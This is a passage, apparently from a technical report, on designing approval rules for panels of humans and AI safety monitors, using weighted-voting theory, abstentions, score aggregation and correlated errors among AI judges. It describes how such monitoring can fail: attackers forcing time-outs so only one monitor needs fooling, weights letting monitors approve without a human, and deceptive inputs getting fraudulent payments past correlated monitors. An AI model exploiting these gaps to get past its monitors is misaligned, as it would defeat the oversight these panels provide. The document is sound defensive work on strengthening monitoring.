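The rule can be carried out with seven votes. Its maximal failing groups are the seven sets of four members outside a team, so the general construction gives one vote for each team, which passes if at least one member of that team approves. Fewer votes are not enough. For example, the members outside ABC are D, E, F and G, and those outside CDE are A, B, F and G. Swapping D and A between these two failing groups gives {A, E, F, G} and {B, D, F, G}, which contain the teams AEF and BDF. By the symmetry of the teams, every two of the seven failing groups are incompatible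 in the same way, so the dimension is 7. A programmer would probably prefer to list the seven teams and check whether all the members of any team have approved.

### Approximate weights

An organisation might also accept weights that give the right answer for almost every group. Einy and Haimanko (2026), in *Large player classes and approximately weighted voting*, measure how far a rule is from being weighted. They scale the weights to add up to 1, then subtract the weight of the lightest approving group from that of the heaviest failing group. The *error* is the smallest value this difference can take across all choices of weights. It is negative for weighted rules and at most 0 for rules with rough weights.

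Einy and Haimanko prove that if a rule passes the 2-trade test, its error is at most (log₂ *d* + 2) / *s*, where *d* is the number of member classes and *s* is the size of the smallest class. For three classes, the bound is about 3.6% of the total weight if each class has 100 members, but about 90% if each has four, which guarantees almost nothing. The theorem is therefore more useful for electorates than for panels of reviewers.

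A rule can be ranked and still lack such a guarantee. Suppose a panel has equal numbers of humans and monitors, and an action needs both a majority of the humans and a majority of the whole panel. This rule is ranked but fails the 2-trade test. As the panel grows, the error rises towards one sixth of the total weight.

Even a small error leaves some groups on the wrong side of the quota. One of Einy and Haimanko's examples has three kinds of member, with weights of 20, 15 and 12. A group approves if its total weight is at least 59, unless it is exactly 60. Adding a member never turns an approval into a failure, because each member adds at least 12. The rule passes the 2-trade test but doesn't have even rough weights. With five members of each kind, the error is only 1/235.

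An organisation that keeps these weights must choose which mistakes to make. A quota of 59 lets the 16 groups that weigh exactly 60 approve when they should fail. A quota of 61 makes the 250 groups that weigh exactly 59 fail when they should approve. Both are small shares of the 32,768 possible groups.

Einy and Haimanko also give an upper bound on the fraction of all groups that the best weights misclassify. For three classes, the bound is about 6.1 divided by the square root of the smallest class size, so it falls below 10% only when each class has at least about 3,700 members. The actual fraction can be much smaller, as in the 15-member example.

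### What a misclassified group means for safety

If the weights give a failing group enough total weight to pass, the panel approves every action that exactly this group approves, including harmful ones. If they give an approving group too little, the panel blocks actions that should go ahead, which causes delays and may require a human to step in. A count of misclassified groups does not distinguish between these two mistakes.

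Suppose two humans and four monitors use the rule "three approvals, at least one from a human". An earlier section showed that it has no weights, but some weighted rules come close:

| Weighted rule, with humans first | Misclassified groups, out of 64 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| [7; 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2] | 1 | The four monitors can approve without a human |
| [5; 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1] | 1 | The two humans can approve without a third member |
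| [5; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1] | 12 | One human and two monitors can no longer approve |

The first two rules misclassify the same number of groups, and the last misclassifies many more. But the first no longer guarantees that a human has approved, while the last only makes approval harder. If the rule is meant to prevent harmful actions, the last is the safest of the three.

The fraction of misclassified groups is also a poor predictor of how often the panel will make a mistake, because members do not approve at random. Monitors built on the same model may often approve the same actions. The group of all four monitors is only one of 64, but it could be the one that approves whenever both humans have doubts about an action.

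### Software that accepts only weights and a quota

Some approval systems can carry out only weighted rules. The XRP Ledger, a blockchain for payments, lets an account holder list people or devices that can sign the account's transactions. According to the official documentation page *Multi-Signing*, a list can have 1 to 32 signers, each with a weight of at most 65,535. A transaction is valid if its signers' weights add up to at least the quota, called the quorum on the ledger.

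The documentation gives the example of a chief executive with weight 3, three vice-presidents with weight 2 and three directors with weight 1, with a quorum of 3. Approval can come from the chief executive alone, any two vice-presidents, a vice-president and a director, or all three directors. A higher weight does not always give a signer more authority, as [51; 49, 49, 2] shows, although the same page describes it that way.

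A signer list cannot express the one-of-each rule. An account can have only one list, and the reference page *SignerList* rules out using one multi-signature as part of another. The account holder therefore cannot require approval from both a list of humans and a list of monitors.

By the determinant bound from the previous section, every weighted rule on up to 14 members can be written with weights of at most 65,535, so the limit on weights excludes none of them. It can exclude some rules on larger panels. For example, Kurz and Napel calculated that the smallest whole-number weights for the population vote of the 28-member EU Council add up to more than 29 million, while the weights of 28 signers can total less than 2 million at most.

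Software that accepts logical conditions can carry out any approval rule. The one-of-each rule becomes "(H1 or H2) and (M1 or M2)". Many systems can express more than a single weighted vote but not every logical condition. For example, some allow several approval lists and require a minimum number of approvals from each. Such a system can require a majority in each of two panels, but it may not let an action pass in either of two ways.

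More flexible software is harder to audit. An auditor can check a single weighted vote by redoing one sum. If the rule uses several weighted votes that must all pass, the log can record each total and quota, so the auditor can also see which condition stopped an action. A mistake can be hard to spot in a long formula with many exceptions, so the organisation should generate the minimal approving groups from the formula and check that they are the ones it intended.

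### When to change the rule and when to change the software

The organisation should change the software if the condition that rules out weights is meant to guarantee something, such as that a human has approved every payment or that two providers' monitors have checked it. Approximate weights are risky here because misclassifying a single group can break the guarantee. In the common schemes, adding a second weighted vote is usually enough to keep it.

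If the organisation cannot change the software, it can look for a stricter weighted rule, under which any group that can approve an action could also approve it under the original rule. The only errors are then rejections of actions that the original rule would have approved. For two humans and four monitors, [5; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1] is such a rule. Requiring unanimity always works too, but it gives everyone a veto, which may be impractical. Before adopting a stricter rule, the organisation should estimate how many legitimate actions the rule will delay.

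It can also add a program that checks the full rule and signs with its own key. If that key is the only one the payment system accepts, the system can carry out any rule the program can check. But anyone who takes control of the program can then approve payments alone. Requiring signatures from both the program and a human limits this danger because each has a veto.

Changing the rule makes more sense when nobody intended the condition that rules out weights. An organisation may have added a fourth monitor without noticing that its rule could no longer be written with weights, or may have listed approving groups one by one and accidentally left out a few. Members can start by discussing the specific groups in the certificate. If they agree that one of its failing groups should be able to approve, or that one of its approving groups should not, they can correct the rule and run the linear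 program again. If they decide that every group in the certificate is classified correctly, no single weighted vote can express the rule they want.

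## Missing verdicts, abstentions and graded scores

A monitor that times out has neither approved an action nor rejected it, and a human reviewer may abstain because the action lies outside their expertise. A panel can apply the yes-or-no theory only if it first decides whether to count each missing verdict or abstention as a yes or a no. The Council of the European Union usually counts an abstention as a no, but counts it as a yes on basic constitutional questions, according to Lindner's *Voting Games with Abstention* (2005).

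Under many rules, a missing verdict is neither an approval nor a rejection. Suppose two monitors check an action, and it passes if more of them approve it than reject it. If M1 approves and M2 times out, the action passes, but it would fail if M2 rejected it, so a time-out is not a rejection. If both time out, the action fails, but it would pass if M1 approved it, so a time-out is not an approval. The rule therefore needs a third input level, between rejection and approval, for time-outs.

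### Rules with several levels of approval

Josep Freixas and William Zwicker published a general theory of such rules in 2003, and *Probabilistic power indices for games with abstention* (Freixas and Palacios, 2008) restates its definitions. Each member chooses one of *j* ordered levels, such as yes, abstain and no. A *profile* records every member's choice, and the rule specifies which profiles pass. An action passes if everyone chooses the highest level and fails if everyone chooses the lowest. Moving a member to a higher level never turns a pass into a fail. With two levels, these are the approval rules of the earlier sections.

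A weighted rule now gives each member one number for each level, and a member's number never falls as the level rises. The action passes if the numbers for the levels the members choose add up to at least the quota. Subtracting the same amount from all of one member's numbers and from the quota changes no outcome, so we can set every member's number for abstaining to 0. A yes then counts zero or more, and a no counts zero or less. A member's no can lower the total by more than its yes would raise it. For the two monitors above, a yes counts 1, a no counts −1 and the quota is 1.

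The trading test still works if it counts each level separately. A certificate now consists of a list of passing profiles and an equally long list of failing ones, where each member chooses each level equally often in both lists. Weights exist exactly when there is no such certificate, a condition known as *grade trade robustness*. A certificate rules out weights because every member would add the same amount to both lists.

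The converse follows from the theorem of the alternative, as it did for two levels. The resulting numbers may give a member's abstention more weight than the same member's yes. But then every action that passes with the yes would also pass with the abstention, and the rule already guarantees the reverse. The two levels therefore always have the same effect for that member, so we can give them the same number.

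If the members of a yes-or-no panel are interchangeable, its approval rule is always *k-of-n*, which can be written as a weighted vote. When members can also time out, some rules that treat them all alike can't be written this way. One example is a panel of eight monitors that passes an action if at least three approve it and more approve than reject.

| Profile | Approve | Reject | Time out | Outcome |
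|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, first | M1, M2, M3 | M7, M8 | M4, M5, M6 | Passes |
| Before, second | M1, M2, M4 | M5, M6 | M3, M7, M8 | Passes |
| After, first | M1, M2 | None | M3 to M8 | Fails, with too few approvals |
| After, second | M1 to M4 | M5 to M8 | None | Fails, with a tie |

Each monitor gives the same two verdicts before and after the trade, so no weights can express the rule. *Anonymous yes-no voting with abstention and multiple levels of approval* (Freixas and Zwicker, 2009) counts the rules that treat all members as interchangeable. If members can vote yes, abstain or no, there are 2^(*n* + 1) − 2 such rules for *n* members. A panel of eight therefore has 510, compared with eight if everyone must vote yes or no.

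### The Security Council with and without abstentions

If members can only vote yes or no, the United Nations Security Council follows the weighted rule from the first section, with a quota of 39 and weights of 7 for each of the five permanent members and 1 for each of the ten others. An abstention by a permanent member would work as a veto under this rule, because it would add nothing to the total.

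In practice, a permanent member of the UN Security Council does not block a resolution by abstaining or being absent. A resolution needs nine yes votes, and no permanent member may vote against it. Lindner gives the example of 1950, when the Soviet Union was boycotting the council. The council still passed a resolution to send UN forces to Korea, which the Soviet Union strongly opposed.

The weights are simpler when members can abstain. A yes from any member counts 1, a permanent member's no counts −6, everything else counts 0, and the quota is 9. If no permanent member votes no, the total is the number of yes votes. If at least one does, the total is at most 14 − 6 = 8, which is below the quota. −6 is the weakest whole-number weight that preserves the veto, because with −5 the total could reach 9 and the resolution would pass.

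We can recover the first set of weights from the second by adding 6 to each of a permanent member's numbers and 30 to the quota:

| Quota 39 | Yes | Abstain | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent member | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Other member | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the middle column from this table gives the yes-or-no version. A permanent member who abstains still contributes 6 of the 7 points, so nine non-permanent members can pass a resolution while all five permanent members abstain.

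In *A Parameterization for a class of Complete Games with Abstention*, Freixas, Tchantcho and Tsague (2017) derive these weights from a system of inequalities. Comparing every profile that barely passes with every profile that barely fails would take 625,625 inequalities. Counting how many members of each class choose each level reduces the number to 12.

### The power to start and the power to stop

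When members can abstain, a weighted rule does not always rank them by influence. Freixas Bosch, Tchantcho and Tedjeugang (2013), in *Voting games with abstention*, proposed new versions of the influence order to restore the link between weights and rankings.

When members can abstain, a rule can be written as weighted votes with a quota even if its members can't all be ranked by influence. Suppose two monitors and a human auditor check an action, which passes if at least one monitor approves it and the auditor does not object. This rule can be written with a quota of 1 if a monitor's yes counts 1, the auditor's no counts −2 and everything else counts 0. But neither a monitor nor the auditor has at least as much influence as the other in every case. If everyone else abstains, a monitor's yes passes the action and the auditor's yes does not. If one monitor has said yes and the other monitor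 and the auditor have said no, the action passes if the auditor switches to abstaining but still fails if the monitor who said no does.

If nobody abstains, the rule is [3; 2, 1, 1], in which the auditor has a veto and ranks above the other two members. An organisation that tests its rule only on complete sets of verdicts would miss the difference that abstentions make.

Freixas and Palacios measure these two kinds of influence as the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it. The two measures are always proportional for yes-or-no rules, but they need not be when members can abstain. In the auditor's panel, the auditor has the most power to prevent action but the least power to initiate it. The panel has 27 profiles, of which 10 pass. The auditor can make all 10 fail by choosing a lower level, while each monitor can make only 4 fail. Of the 17 failing profiles, the auditor can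 make 5 pass by choosing a higher level, while each monitor can make 8 pass.

### Three ways to treat a missing verdict

Suppose five monitors check an action and some of them time out. The organisation could count a missing verdict as a rejection and require three approvals. It could ignore missing verdicts and follow the majority of the monitors that respond. Or it could follow that majority only if at least three monitors respond.

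| Approve, reject, time out | Missing counts as rejection | Majority of those who respond | Majority, with at least three responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 2 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 1, 0, 4 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 2, 0, 3 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 2, 1, 2 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 2, 2, 1 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Under the first treatment, which is the ordinary three-of-five rule, a time-out can delay a harmless action but cannot help a harmful one get approved. Under the second, an attacker who can make four monitors time out needs to fool only the fifth.

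The third and fourth rows of the table show a flaw in the third treatment. With two approvals and three time-outs, the action fails because too few monitors have responded. If one of the monitors that timed out then rejects the action, there are three responses and a majority in favour, so the action passes. An engineer who reruns a monitor after a time-out could therefore get an action approved *because* the monitor rejected it.

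Many parliaments have the same flaw. Laruelle and Valenciano (2010), in *Majorities with a quorum*, list the Belgian Chamber of Representatives and the Italian Chamber of Deputies among those that require a simple majority and the attendance of at least half the members. An opponent of a bill may then do better to stay at home than to vote against it. *Preferences, actions and voting rules* (2012) notes that such tactics are impossible under yes-or-no rules. Until 1890 the US Congress counted only yes and no votes towards its minimum attendance, so even members who were present could hurt a bill more by abstaining than by voting no. Speaker Thomas Reed changed the rule to count everyone present.

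Rules of this kind fall outside Freixas and Zwicker's theory because "reject" and "time out" no longer have a fixed order. No single weighted vote can express the five-monitor version, even if the numbers for each level can be in any order. If M1 and M2 approve and the others time out, a rejection by M5 turns a fail into a pass, so M5's rejection must count more than its timeout. If M1 and M2 approve, M3 rejects, and M4 and M5 time out, a rejection by M5 turns a pass into a fail, so it must also count less than its timeout. The rule can be written as two weighted votes that must both pass. In the first, a rejection counts −1 and the quota is 1. In the second, every response counts 1 and the quota is 3.

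The organisation can avoid the problem by setting a minimum number of *approvals* instead of responses, because an extra rejection can then never lead to approval. Laruelle and Valenciano report such a rule for referendums in Germany, where a proposal needed a majority and the support of a quarter of the electorate. For five monitors, a rule that requires a majority of those who respond and at least two approvals can be written as a single weighted vote, in which an approval counts 2, a rejection −1 and a time-out 0, with a quota of 3. Larger panels may need two weighted votes for such a rule, as the example with eight monitors shows.

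The organisation can also distinguish between a reviewer who abstains and a monitor that times out. Laruelle and Valenciano suggest a majority rule in which abstentions count as neutral and absences count against the proposal. On a panel, an approval would count 1, an abstention 0, and a time-out or rejection −1, with a quota of 1. Approvals must then outnumber rejections and time-outs combined, so more than half of the panel must approve or deliberately abstain. This sets a minimum number of responses, but failing to respond never harms a proposal more than rejecting it does. Laruelle and Valenciano knew of no parliament that used this rule.

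### Scores cut before the vote, or added

Many monitors return a score instead of a verdict. The panel can use a threshold to turn each score into a verdict and then vote, or it can add the scores and compare the total with a quota. Suppose three monitors rate how safe an action is from 0 to 10. One organisation treats a score of 6 or more as an approval and requires two approvals. Another requires a total of 18, which is an average of 6.

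| Scores | Cut at 6, then two of three | Added, with a quota of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 0 | Passes, with two approvals | Fails, with 12 |
| 10, 5, 5 | Fails, with one approval | Passes, with 20 |

Both are weighted rules with eleven levels. In the first, scores from 0 to 5 count 0, scores from 6 to 10 count 1, and the quota is 2. In the second, each score counts as itself. An organisation can also choose other numbers for the levels, and the next section describes how to derive them from error rates.

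Some rules that add scores cannot be reproduced by any cut. For example, two monitors might each give a score of 0, 1 or 2, with a total of at least 2 needed to pass. A cut between 0 and 1 would treat the first monitor's 1 and 2 the same, but when the other monitor gives 0, a 2 passes and a 1 fails. A cut between 1 and 2 would treat the first monitor's 0 and 1 the same, but when the other monitor gives 1, a 1 passes and a 0 fails.

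Adding scores cannot reproduce every rule that first turns scores into approvals and refusals, either. Suppose the panel does this with a cut at 6 and then applies the one-of-each rule. The usual certificate still works if we replace each approval in it with a score of 8 and each refusal with a score of 3, so no choice of numbers for the scores can express the rule.

Researchers in multi-criteria sorting, who develop methods for placing options in categories such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", study both approaches. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (Ersek Uyanık, 2023) examines a method that compares an option with a limit on each criterion, then checks whether the criteria it meets form a sufficient set. The method is *non-compensatory*, because an excellent score on one criterion cannot make up for missing the limit on another. If weights and a threshold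 determine which sets are sufficient, it becomes a simpler method called MR-Sort. The criteria correspond to panel members, so whether MR-Sort is enough is the same question as whether an approval rule can be written as a weighted vote. A competing method, UTADIS, instead assigns values to the scores and adds them up.

Ersek Uyanık warns against asking decision-makers for weights directly, because the same weights mean different things in different models. It is better to ask about concrete cases. An organisation could ask its reviewers whether an action with scores of 10, 5 and 5 should go ahead, and whether one with 6, 6 and 0 should. The answers would show whether a high score from one monitor should make up for low scores from the others.

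Adding scores also requires them to be comparable across monitors. If one monitor gives an 8 where another would give a 5, the total favours actions that the first monitor scores highly. Cutting each score into approval or rejection requires only a suitable threshold for each monitor. In the strictest version, an action passes only if every listed member's score reaches the minimum set for that member. *Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index* (2020) calls this a rule with *point-veto*.

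A panel that adds scores can still let any one monitor stop an action. With a quota of 18, scores of 10, 10 and 0 pass despite the third monitor's alarm. If scores of 0, 1 and 2 each count as −3 instead, one such score limits the total to 17, so the action fails whatever the other two scores are. The −6 for a permanent member of the Security Council works the same way. The panel can also have a third outcome, for example by sending totals from 12 to 17 to a human and blocking anything lower.

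Missing scores also need a number. If the panel averages the scores it receives and requires at least 6, a time-out counts the same as a score of exactly 6, so it helps an action more than a 5 would. Software might apply this rule by subtracting 6 from each score it receives and checking that the sum is not negative. If every monitor times out, the sum is 0 and the action passes without any review, unless the software also requires a minimum number of scores to be 6 or higher.

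## Whether the most accurate rule is a weighted one

An organisation can also derive its weights from data. If it has tested the panel's members on actions it already knows to be safe or harmful, it can estimate how often each member is right and look for the approval rule that makes the fewest mistakes. That rule is always a weighted one when members err independently, meaning that one member's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely among safe actions and, separately, among harmful ones.

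### Log-odds weights

Suppose that half of all actions are safe and half are harmful, and that approving a harmful action is as bad as blocking a safe one. Member *i* gives the right verdict with probability *p_i* on actions of either kind. For one particular set of verdicts, in which some members approve and the others refuse, there are two possibilities:

- If the action is safe, the approvers are right and the refusers are wrong. The probability of these verdicts is the product of *p_i* over the approvers and 1 − *p_i* over the refusers.
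- If the action is harmful, the refusers are right. The probability is the product of 1 − *p_i* over the approvers and *p_i* over the refusers.

The panel should approve if the first product is larger. This choice affects no other set of verdicts, so making the better choice for each set gives the best rule overall.

Dividing the first product by the second leaves only the members' odds of being right, *p_i*/(1 − *p_i*). The panel should approve when the approvers' odds, multiplied together, exceed the refusers' odds, multiplied together. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each member has the weight

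*w_i* = ln(*p_i* / (1 − *p_i*)),

and the action passes if the approvers have more than half of the total weight. A member who is right half of the time has weight 0. One who is right less often than that has a negative weight, and the panel would do better to reverse that member's verdicts.

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this result in 1982. Lloyd Shapley had proved it independently in 1979. It appears in Shapley and Grofman (1984), *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, which also credits earlier work on pattern recognition and automata. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) contains a short proof.

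A member's weight depends only on that member's accuracy, but their influence also depends on how accurate the other members are. In an example from Shapley and Grofman, three members have accuracies of 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7. Their weights are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85, so the third member outweighs the other two combined and should decide alone. If the first member's accuracy rises to 0.65, their weight rises to 0.62, and simple majority becomes the best rule.

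### Five monitors

Take five monitors, A to E, whose errors are independent.

| Monitor | Accuracy | Odds of being right | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |
| B and C | 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 each |
| D and E | 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.85 each |

The total weight is 6.66, so a group needs more than 3.33 to approve. A and B have enough with 3.58. A, D and E together also have enough, as do B, C and D, but A and D alone do not. The rule is therefore the same as [5; 3, 2, 2, 1, 1], one of the seven decisive types on five members.

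To find its accuracy, consider A's verdict first:

- **A is right (probability 0.9).** The panel is right if B or C is also right, or if D and E both are. The probability of this is 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.49 = 0.9796.
- **A is wrong (probability 0.1).** The panel is right only if B and C are both right and so is D or E. The probability of this is 0.64 × 0.91 = 0.5824.

Together these give an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.9796 + 0.1 × 0.5824, or 94.0%. Simple majority is right 93.0% of the time, and A alone 90%. The weighted rule is only one percentage point more accurate than simple majority. The two rules differ only when A and one of B or C vote together against the other three monitors.

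The organisation does not need to know the accuracies exactly. If the other four stay the same, the best rule depends on A's accuracy as follows:

| Accuracy of A | Best rule |
|---|---|
| 74.6% to 84.5% | Simple majority |
| 84.5% to 94.1% | [5; 3, 2, 2, 1, 1] |
| 94.1% to 98.9% | [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1] |
| Above 98.9% | A decides alone |

*A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) gives general conditions under which simple majority, a single expert or a rule in between is best.

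Small errors in the estimates matter only near a boundary, but large ones can lead to the wrong rule. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) examines how to weight votes when members' accuracies are estimated from a limited number of tests. There is a provably best way to use the test results if the organisation starts with a probability distribution over the members' possible accuracies, but not if it relies on the observed frequencies alone.

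### Unequal errors and unequal costs

A monitor may be much better at recognising safe actions than harmful ones. Let *f_i* be the probability that member *i* approves a harmful action (the false-approval rate) and *r_i* the probability that the member refuses a safe one (the false-rejection rate). An approval then multiplies the odds that the action is safe by (1 − *r_i*)/*f_i*, and a refusal multiplies them by *r_i*/(1 − *f_i*).

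The logarithms of these two factors are the numbers for "yes" and "no". The difference between them is the member's weight:

*w_i* = ln((1 − *r_i*)/*f_i*) + ln((1 − *f_i*)/*r_i*).

Let *s* be the share of actions that are safe, *L* the cost of approving a harmful action and *c* the cost of blocking a safe one. The quota is then

*q* = ln((1 − *s*)*L* / (*sc*)) + the sum of ln((1 − *f_i*)/*r_i*) over all members.

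The costs and the share of safe actions affect only the quota, so an organisation can become more cautious without changing anyone's weight. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) generalised the earlier results on committees. Engineers use the same formula to combine yes-or-no signals from sensors. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) calls it the Chair–Varshney rule, and *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) derives it under the same assumption of independent errors.

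In the example with five monitors, suppose that approving a harmful action is twenty times as bad as blocking a safe one. The best rule is then [7; 3, 2, 2, 1, 1], which has the same weights as before and a higher quota. It approves 0.7% of harmful actions, down from 6.0%, but blocks 28.3% of safe ones, up from 6.0%. The best quota is lower if harmful actions are rare. When only one action in a hundred is harmful, approving a harmful action has to be at least about 60 times as bad as blocking a safe one for the best quota to stay at 5 or above.

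An organisation that can't quantify harm can instead set a limit on false approvals and block as few safe actions as possible within it. The weights stay the same, and the limit determines the quota.

The formula also implies that a monitor should have a veto if it never refuses a safe action, because its refusal then proves that the action is harmful. A monitor that never approves a harmful action should be able to approve alone.

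For scores and time-outs, each level counts as the logarithm of the ratio of its probability for a safe action to its probability for a harmful one. Suppose a monitor times out on 10% of safe actions and 20% of harmful ones. A time-out counts as ln(0.1/0.2), or −0.69, which is negative because a time-out is evidence of harm. Ben-Yashar and Danziger (2014), in *When Is Voting Optimal?*, prove that yes-or-no votes can always lead to the best decision only if each member's evidence has at most two possible strengths. With more than two, a member who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure may cast the same vote. Allowing abstentions raises the limit to three strengths.

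### When errors are dependent

Monitors built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and the best rule may then have no weights. Suppose four monitors form two pairs, A1 and A2 on one model and B1 and B2 on another. Errors are dependent within each pair but independent between the pairs. Each pair has these probabilities:

| Who approves in a pair | If the action is safe | If it is harmful | Ratio |
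|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Only the first | 0.15 | 0.06 | 2.50 |
| Only the second | 0.15 | 0.06 | 2.50 |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.28 | 2.32 |

With equal priors, and if both kinds of error are equally bad, the panel should approve when the product of the two pairs' ratios is more than 1. If at least one monitor in each pair approves, the product is at least 2.32 × 2.32, or about 5.4. If neither monitor in one of the pairs approves, the product is at most 0.08 × 2.50, or about 0.2. The best rule is therefore the one-of-each rule, "at least one from each pair", which cannot be written with weights.

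A second approval from the same pair of monitors adds little evidence that an action is safe, because a harmful action that gets past one monitor also gets past its partner 82% of the time. An approval from the other pair adds more evidence, but a weighted vote can't reflect this difference, because each monitor's approval adds the same weight regardless of which others have approved.

| Rule | Harmful actions approved | Safe actions blocked | Accuracy |
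|---|---|---|---|
| At least one from each pair | 16.0% | 9.8% | 87.1% |
| [5; 3, 1, 2, 2], with A1 and A2 listed first | 15.3% | 14.3% | 85.2% |
| Three of four | 14.6% | 18.8% | 83.3% |

No weighted rule is more accurate than the one in the second row. Trading {A1, B1} and {A2, B2} for {A1, A2} and {B1, B2} keeps the same four members, so any weights must misclassify at least one of these four groups. The same is true of the trade that starts with {A1, B2} and {A2, B1}. Rejecting one mixed group from each trade, as the second rule does, loses the least accuracy.

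An organisation that assumed the monitors' errors were independent would choose a less accurate rule. Each monitor approves 80% of safe actions and 34% of harmful ones, so the formula gives all four a weight of 2.05 and sets the quota at 4.78, which means at least three of the four must approve an action.

When monitors' verdicts depend on each other, an extra approval can count against an action. The ratio for a pair is slightly lower when both monitors approve than when only one does. If approving a harmful action were 5.6 times as bad as blocking a safe one, the panel would minimise its expected loss by approving when exactly three monitors approve but refusing when all four do. An organisation would probably prefer to audit such cases separately, as with the unanimous verdicts of the Sanhedrin.

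But dependence does not always rule out weights. Shapley and Grofman consider members whose errors are dependent in the same way for every group of a given size. Simple majority is still the best rule if, for every split, the larger side is more likely to be right. Dependence may make such a panel much less accurate without changing which rule is best.

How the voters' errors depend on each other matters more. In another example from Shapley and Grofman, nine voters form three separate groups of three. One unknown member of each group is always wrong, and the other two are each right 90% of the time. A simple majority of all nine is right 88.6% of the time, while taking a majority in each group and then a majority of the groups is right 90.5% of the time. This two-stage rule can't be written as a weighted vote, and for some accuracies it is better than every rule that can.

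Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing dependent members into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc and giving each bloc a log-odds weight. In the example with two pairs, each pair approves if at least one of its monitors does, and the action passes if both pairs approve. This is still a weighted vote, but the voters are the pairs rather than the individual monitors.

### Evidence from panels of AI judges

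Researchers often use panels of language models to grade answers, and three studies from 2026 measure how much the models' errors depend on one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The three datasets had 1,000 items each, and the correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators chose.

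Kohli summarises dependence with the *effective number of votes*, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges would have nine effective votes if they were independent and one if they were identical. On the first dataset *φ* was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48.

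| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Prediction if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first dataset | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second dataset | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two AI answers | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Even when all nine judges agreed on an item in the first dataset, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, since the two judges in each of the three most strongly correlated pairs came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation.

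Kohli then tried to close the gap between the majority's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Weighting the judges by accuracy added 0.2 points on the first dataset and nothing on the others. A method that estimates the judges' error rates without knowing the correct answers closed about 11% of the gap on one task but did worse than simple majority on two others. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% of the gap on one task and reduced accuracy on another.

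These experiments show that better weights recover little of what the panel loses through dependence. Kohli did not test rules such as "at least one from each group", so other kinds of rule might recover more. The effective number of votes cannot show whether they would, because it is the same for every rule. It is 2.6 for the four monitors in two pairs, yet the best rule is almost four points more accurate than three-of-four.

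A panel can be more accurate than its best member even when its effective number of votes is low. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, 21 judge configurations had only about 2.6 effective votes but were more accurate together than any of them alone.

Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, studied seven models that judged whether 3,241 solutions to 463 programming problems were correct. Shu replaced one randomly chosen model's vote with the result of running a fifth of each problem's tests. The effective number of votes fell only slightly, from 2.61 to 2.57, but accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%.

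Accuracy rose by 11.2 points in the 16.2% of cases in which the judges had split four to three. The whole gain came from these cases, because replacing one vote cannot change any other result. The panel can therefore skip the tests when the margin is wider, which saves money if they are expensive. Letting the tests overrule any four-three majority raised accuracy to 85.6%. Shu notes that this is equivalent to a majority vote in which the tests have two votes and each of the seven judges has one.

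The log-odds formula suggests giving the partial tests even more influence. A program that fails them also fails the full set, which Shu used to define correctness, so the partial tests never reject a correct program and should have a veto. On their own they were right 87.6% of the time, and the best single judge was right 87.2% of the time, both more often than any of the panel's rules.

### From judges to safety monitors

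These studies give an organisation good reason to doubt that nine AI monitors provide nine independent checks, but they do not provide error rates for its own panel. The judges graded sentences, product labels and code, and nobody was trying to deceive them. Many were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But newer models are not necessarily more independent. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models in which the largest and most accurate ones had the most strongly correlated errors.

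A more basic problem is that the effective number of votes combines mistakes on harmful actions with mistakes on safe ones. In the example with two pairs, the correlation between partners' errors is 0.73 on harmful actions but only 0.06 on safe ones. If one action in a hundred is harmful, the correlation over all actions is 0.07, and the four monitors appear to have 3.7 effective votes. The organisation would conclude that its monitors are nearly independent, although partners usually fail together on harmful actions. It should therefore measure the correlation between errors separately for harmful and safe actions.

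*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested monitors that approve or block payments. Each of the twelve monitors paired one of four small models with one of three sources of evidence, such as the invoice or the company's own supplier records. Most of the test cases included an attempt to mislead the monitors. A rule that required approvals from monitors using at least two different sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while a log-odds vote blocked 7.4% and a simple majority vote blocked 57.1%. The two-source rule and the log-odds vote each approved 0.1% of fraudulent payments.

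With four monitors on each source, the two-source rule cannot be written as a weighted vote, for the same reason as the rule that requires two model providers. The two-source rule worked because the monitors that wrongly approved a payment almost always shared a source. Sharing a model mattered much less, so an organisation should find out which monitors fail together before it divides them into groups.

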